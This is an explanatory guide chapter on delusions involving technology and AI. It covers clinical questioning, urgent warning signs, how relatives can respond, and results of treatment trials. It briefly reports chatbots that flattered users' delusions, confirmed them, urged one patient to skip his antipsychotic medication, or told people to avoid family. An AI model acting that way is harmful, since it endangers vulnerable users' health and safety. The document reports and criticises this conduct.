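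Shared beliefs cause another difficulty, because the standard definition of a delusion exempts beliefs that other members of a person's culture or subculture accept. In *‘Mind Control’ Experiences on the Internet*, Bell, Maiden and colleagues (2006) studied accounts of mind control published on the web. They thought delusions had very probably influenced the accounts, but also found that an online community had formed around these beliefs. Taken literally, the exemption would mean that a person's belief no longer counts as a delusion once they find enough people online who share it.

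Bokhari and colleagues recommend asking every patient about devices, social media and beliefs about algorithms, just as doctors already ask about drugs and recent stress. They also suggest asking how the person got on with technology before the trouble began, since both unfamiliarity and intense, solitary use seem to increase risk. Alaina Burns, who led the study of technology delusions at UCLA, asks her patients such questions every week. Her examples in UCLA Health's *Social media reinforces delusions. It’s making schizophrenia harder to treat* include whether the person avoids the internet, has recently replaced their phone, or thinks famous people are posting about them.

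### The Martha Mitchell effect

Mistaking a true report for a delusion is now called the Martha Mitchell effect, after the wife of President Nixon's attorney general. Mental health practitioners took her persistent reports of corruption in the White House for delusions until the Watergate investigation proved her right. Bell and colleagues note that clinicians make little effort to check patients' claims of persecution, for understandable reasons. A doctor with a 20-minute appointment can't investigate an employer, but a colleague can often spend ten minutes looking up a name or phoning a relative.

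The documented cases of hidden influence make this more pressing. If one of the Chinese dissidents had told a doctor that a foreign state was sending them messages from fake American officials, the claim would have been true but sounded like a textbook delusion.

Clinicians who know little about technology may treat an accurate remark about a personalised feed as a symptom, or dismiss a belief that needs attention. Even specialists can concede too much to the belief. In her essay, Burns states as fact that phones listen to us and laptop cameras watch us, although the large test of Android apps found none that secretly sent audio. If a doctor told Martin this, he would reasonably take it as expert confirmation.

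A person can also be both right and ill, as James Tilly Matthews may have been. Someone with a real tracker on their phone may come to believe that every passer-by is part of a plot, and would need help with both the tracker and the fear.

### Signs that someone needs help soon

Some changes call for help within days or hours, whatever the truth of the belief:

- The person has barely slept for several nights, especially if they seem full of energy.
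- They have withdrawn from friends, work or meals, or hide long conversations with a chatbot.
- They expect an attack, or keep a weapon within reach.
- They plan to act on messages, for example by confronting somebody, travelling somewhere or giving away money.
- A chatbot has told them to stop taking medicine or to avoid their family, and they are doing it.
- They talk about dying, or hear voices giving orders.

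Adam Hourican, who went out into the street with a hammer, showed at least two of these signs. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who thought coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages, and a chatbot he called Noah encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic medication.

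Three-quarters of people with long-lasting persecutory delusions have suicidal thoughts, according to *Efficacy of a 6-month supported online programme (Feeling Safer)*. Asking directly about suicide is safe, because it doesn't put the idea into someone's head. A chatbot is a poor substitute for that conversation because, according to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, it may fail to recognise the danger.

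If anyone is in immediate danger, the helper should call the local emergency number or contact the nearest emergency department. The caller should say that this is a mental health crisis and mention any weapons. Sudden confusion or a fever also needs urgent medical care, because an infection or a drug can cause the same beliefs. Many countries have a crisis line for people with suicidal thoughts.

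In less urgent cases, a family doctor or local clinic can arrange an assessment, and some areas have a service for first episodes of psychosis that relatives can call directly. Privacy rules may stop a doctor from telling relatives anything, but the doctor can still listen to them. The police or a domestic abuse service can help if the person fears someone in particular, such as a former partner. It is wise to contact them from a device that the feared individual has never handled.

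### What to say and what to avoid

Martin's sister could begin by asking what the past week has been like. She might then say, "That sounds frightening. I don't see it the way you do, but I'd like to help you get some sleep." This tells him honestly that she disagrees without starting a debate. Arguing about the router would probably lead him to defend his theory and think up new reasons for it. If she pretended to agree, he would treat her agreement as support for the belief, and he might stop trusting her once he found out.

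She can also acknowledge that apps do record what he watches, companies do trade in personal data, and some employers do monitor staff. It helps to be exact, because saying "they know everything about all of us" would be false and would frighten him more. Mocking him is likely to end the conversation, and if she secretly changed the settings on his phone, he could discover that someone really was interfering with it.

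Even people with serious delusions often have some doubt. *Comparison of a theoretically driven cognitive therapy (the Feeling Safe Programme)* (Freeman, Emsley and colleagues, 2021) describes a British treatment trial that accepted only patients who had held a persecutory delusion for at least three months and were at least 60% sure of it. Only 41 of the 130 said they were 100% sure. It is therefore reasonable to ask "How sure are you today?", which is kinder than "Do you really believe that?"

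The team treating the 19-year-old took a similar approach to his chatbot. They asked about his relationship with it rather than debating whether Noah was right, and told him they were worried that its advice about medication had put his health at risk. He and the team agreed that he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for short tasks with someone present, and join a group for people with social anxiety. About three months later, he held his beliefs less firmly and felt that the chatbot had misled him. However, he had also switched from tablets to regular injections, which may have caused most of this change.

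With a feed, the equivalent steps are to keep the phone out of the bedroom at night, turn off autoplay and notifications, and clear the viewing history. It works better to agree on these steps with the person than to take their phone away, because losing it also cuts them off from friends and may seem to them like part of the plot.

It also helps to involve someone else the person trusts. Relatives often come under suspicion, as Martin's sister did when she suggested a software update, and an old friend or neighbour may then be better able to help.

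A reader who holds the belief can take the same steps without giving it up first. They could tell one person they trust, put their phone away at night and see a doctor. They don't need to persuade the doctor that an AI is involved, since "I'm frightened and I haven't slept properly for two weeks" is reason enough for an appointment.

### Why checking can keep the fear alive

A person who fears their feed may scroll through it every hour to make sure it contains no new message. If they find nothing, they feel better for a few minutes and then wonder what they missed. If they find something that seems to be one, which becomes more likely the longer they look, the fear grows. Asking a partner or a chatbot for reassurance twenty times a day can have the same effect. Bokhari and colleagues list checking and reassurance seeking among the things that may keep technology delusions going.

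This is why the 20-day test with dice suits only a calm and curious person. A frightened person may lie awake worrying about a single lucky hit.

Therapists use tests too, but theirs usually involve giving up a precaution. Martin might write down what he expects to happen if he leaves the router on for an evening, then leave it on and compare what happens with what he wrote.

### What treatment trials have found

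The best evidence concerns persecutory delusions in general. In *Effects of cognitive behaviour therapy for worry on persecutory delusions* (2015), Freeman, Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 150 patients to usual care, either alone or with six sessions of therapy for worry. The therapists didn't challenge the delusion. They taught patients to notice when worry started, to confine it to about 20 minutes a day and to plan activities for the times when they worried most. After eight weeks, the therapy group scored 2.1 points lower than the other group on a 24-point scale of delusions, and the benefit was still present at the final check at 24 weeks. The other group received no extra sessions, so some of the benefit may have come from a therapist's attention.

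The 2021 trial dealt with that problem by giving every patient a therapist. Of the 130 patients, 64 received the Feeling Safe Programme, in which they chose what to work on, such as sleep, worry, self-confidence or dropping precautions. The other 66 received befriending, in which the same psychologists offered sympathy and everyday conversation, as a good friend might, without confronting them. Both treatments lasted six months.

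| | Feeling Safe | Befriending |
|---|---|---|
| Average conviction at the start | 87% | 86% |
| Average conviction after 6 months | 49% | 60% |
| Average conviction after 12 months | 50% | 59% |
| Less than 50% sure after 6 months | 51% | 35% |

Conviction at six months was 10.7 points lower with Feeling Safe (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 19.8), after adjustment for the patients' starting scores. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Nearly all the patients also took antipsychotic medication, so the trial doesn't show that therapy can replace it.

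Freeman and colleagues believe these are the largest treatment effects reported for persistent delusions, but that depends on how the effects are measured. They divided the 10.7 points by the spread of scores before treatment, which was narrow because everyone had to be at least 60% sure to take part, and got an effect of 0.86 standard deviations. Dividing by the much wider spread after treatment gives about 0.34, which is similar to the 0.3 to 0.4 that *A life more ordinary* reports for older forms of cognitive therapy. However, few of the older trials used a comparison as tough as befriending.

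Conviction also fell by 26 points with befriending. The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of this fall befriending caused, but the result is mildly encouraging for relatives who have patience but no training. The trial gives less support to the idea that dropping precautions is the key to recovery. Patients in both groups gave up precautions to a similar extent, and giving them up explained only about 11% of Feeling Safe's advantage.

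Other results are mixed. *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)* reports a German trial with 94 patients. The therapy, given over 25 sessions, improved worry and sleep but did not significantly reduce delusions compared with a waiting list. *Cognitive behavioural treatment of insomnia in individuals with persistent persecutory delusions* (Myers, Startup and Freeman, 2011) describes 15 patients who were given four sessions of therapy for insomnia. Persecutory thinking fell by at least a quarter in eight of them, according to *The effects of using cognitive behavioural therapy to improve sleep*. The 2011 study had no comparison group, so some of these patients might have improved without the therapy.

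Early intervention services treat a first episode of psychosis with medication, therapy, family support and help with work or study. In 2018 Christoph Correll and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials with 2,176 patients. About 32% of patients in early intervention services went into hospital during treatment, compared with 42% of those in ordinary care. In Denmark's OPUS trial, most of the clinical advantage had faded five years after treatment began, so people may need support for longer than these services usually provide.

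### Therapy for beliefs about the internet and AI

Evidence about technology delusions in particular comes mostly from single cases. *'Internet Delusions'* (Bell, Grech and colleagues, 2005) describes four patients. One had looked up an ingredient on a chewing gum packet, followed the search results, and decided that she had uncovered a terrorist network and that the authorities were bugging her. Bokhari and colleagues describe how a patient in the series and a clinician used the internet together to test specific predictions of the patient's belief, and eventually found evidence against it. Therapists call this kind of joint testing collaborative empiricism. *'Internet Delusion' Responsive to Cognitive Therapy* (Duggal, Jagadheesan and Nizamie, 2002) reports that a man who believed the internet controlled him also responded well to therapy.

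Mind Hacks' *internet delusions* (2005), written by a member of Bell's team, argues that technology delusions are easier to treat than beliefs about spirits, because a machine's claimed powers can be tested, while a spirit's have no limits. A hidden superintelligence is more like a spirit, since a believer can always credit it with another ability. A therapist would probably do better to test a narrower claim, such as the person's prediction that if they leave their phone at home, strangers will follow them.

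Bokhari and colleagues found no trials of teaching people with technology delusions how algorithms work, and no evidence that antipsychotics work better or worse for these delusions than for others. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* recommends teaching patients about sycophancy and involving their families. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests agreeing on limits to chatbot use during acute illness. These ideas are sensible, but neither paper offers trial results to support them. *The Parallel Consultation* notes that patients sometimes admit to using a chatbot without disclosing what they told it, so doctors may lack relevant information.

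### What chatbot makers do

*AI psychosis is not a new threat* gives an example of a safer reply to a user with delusions, in which the chatbot acknowledges the distress, offers other explanations without endorsing the belief, and encourages the person to seek human help. The large AI companies have adopted similar aims. In instructions published in 2025, Anthropic told Claude not to reinforce beliefs that seemed to come from psychosis or mania, to share its concerns openly, and to suggest talking to a professional or someone the user trusts.

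In October 2025, OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 mental health professionals to improve ChatGPT's replies. In a test of difficult mental health conversations, 92% of the updated model's replies met the company's standards, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the test and the standards, and has since replaced the tested model with newer ones. The clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed only about three-quarters of the time, so even experts often differ on what a chatbot should say to a frightened person.
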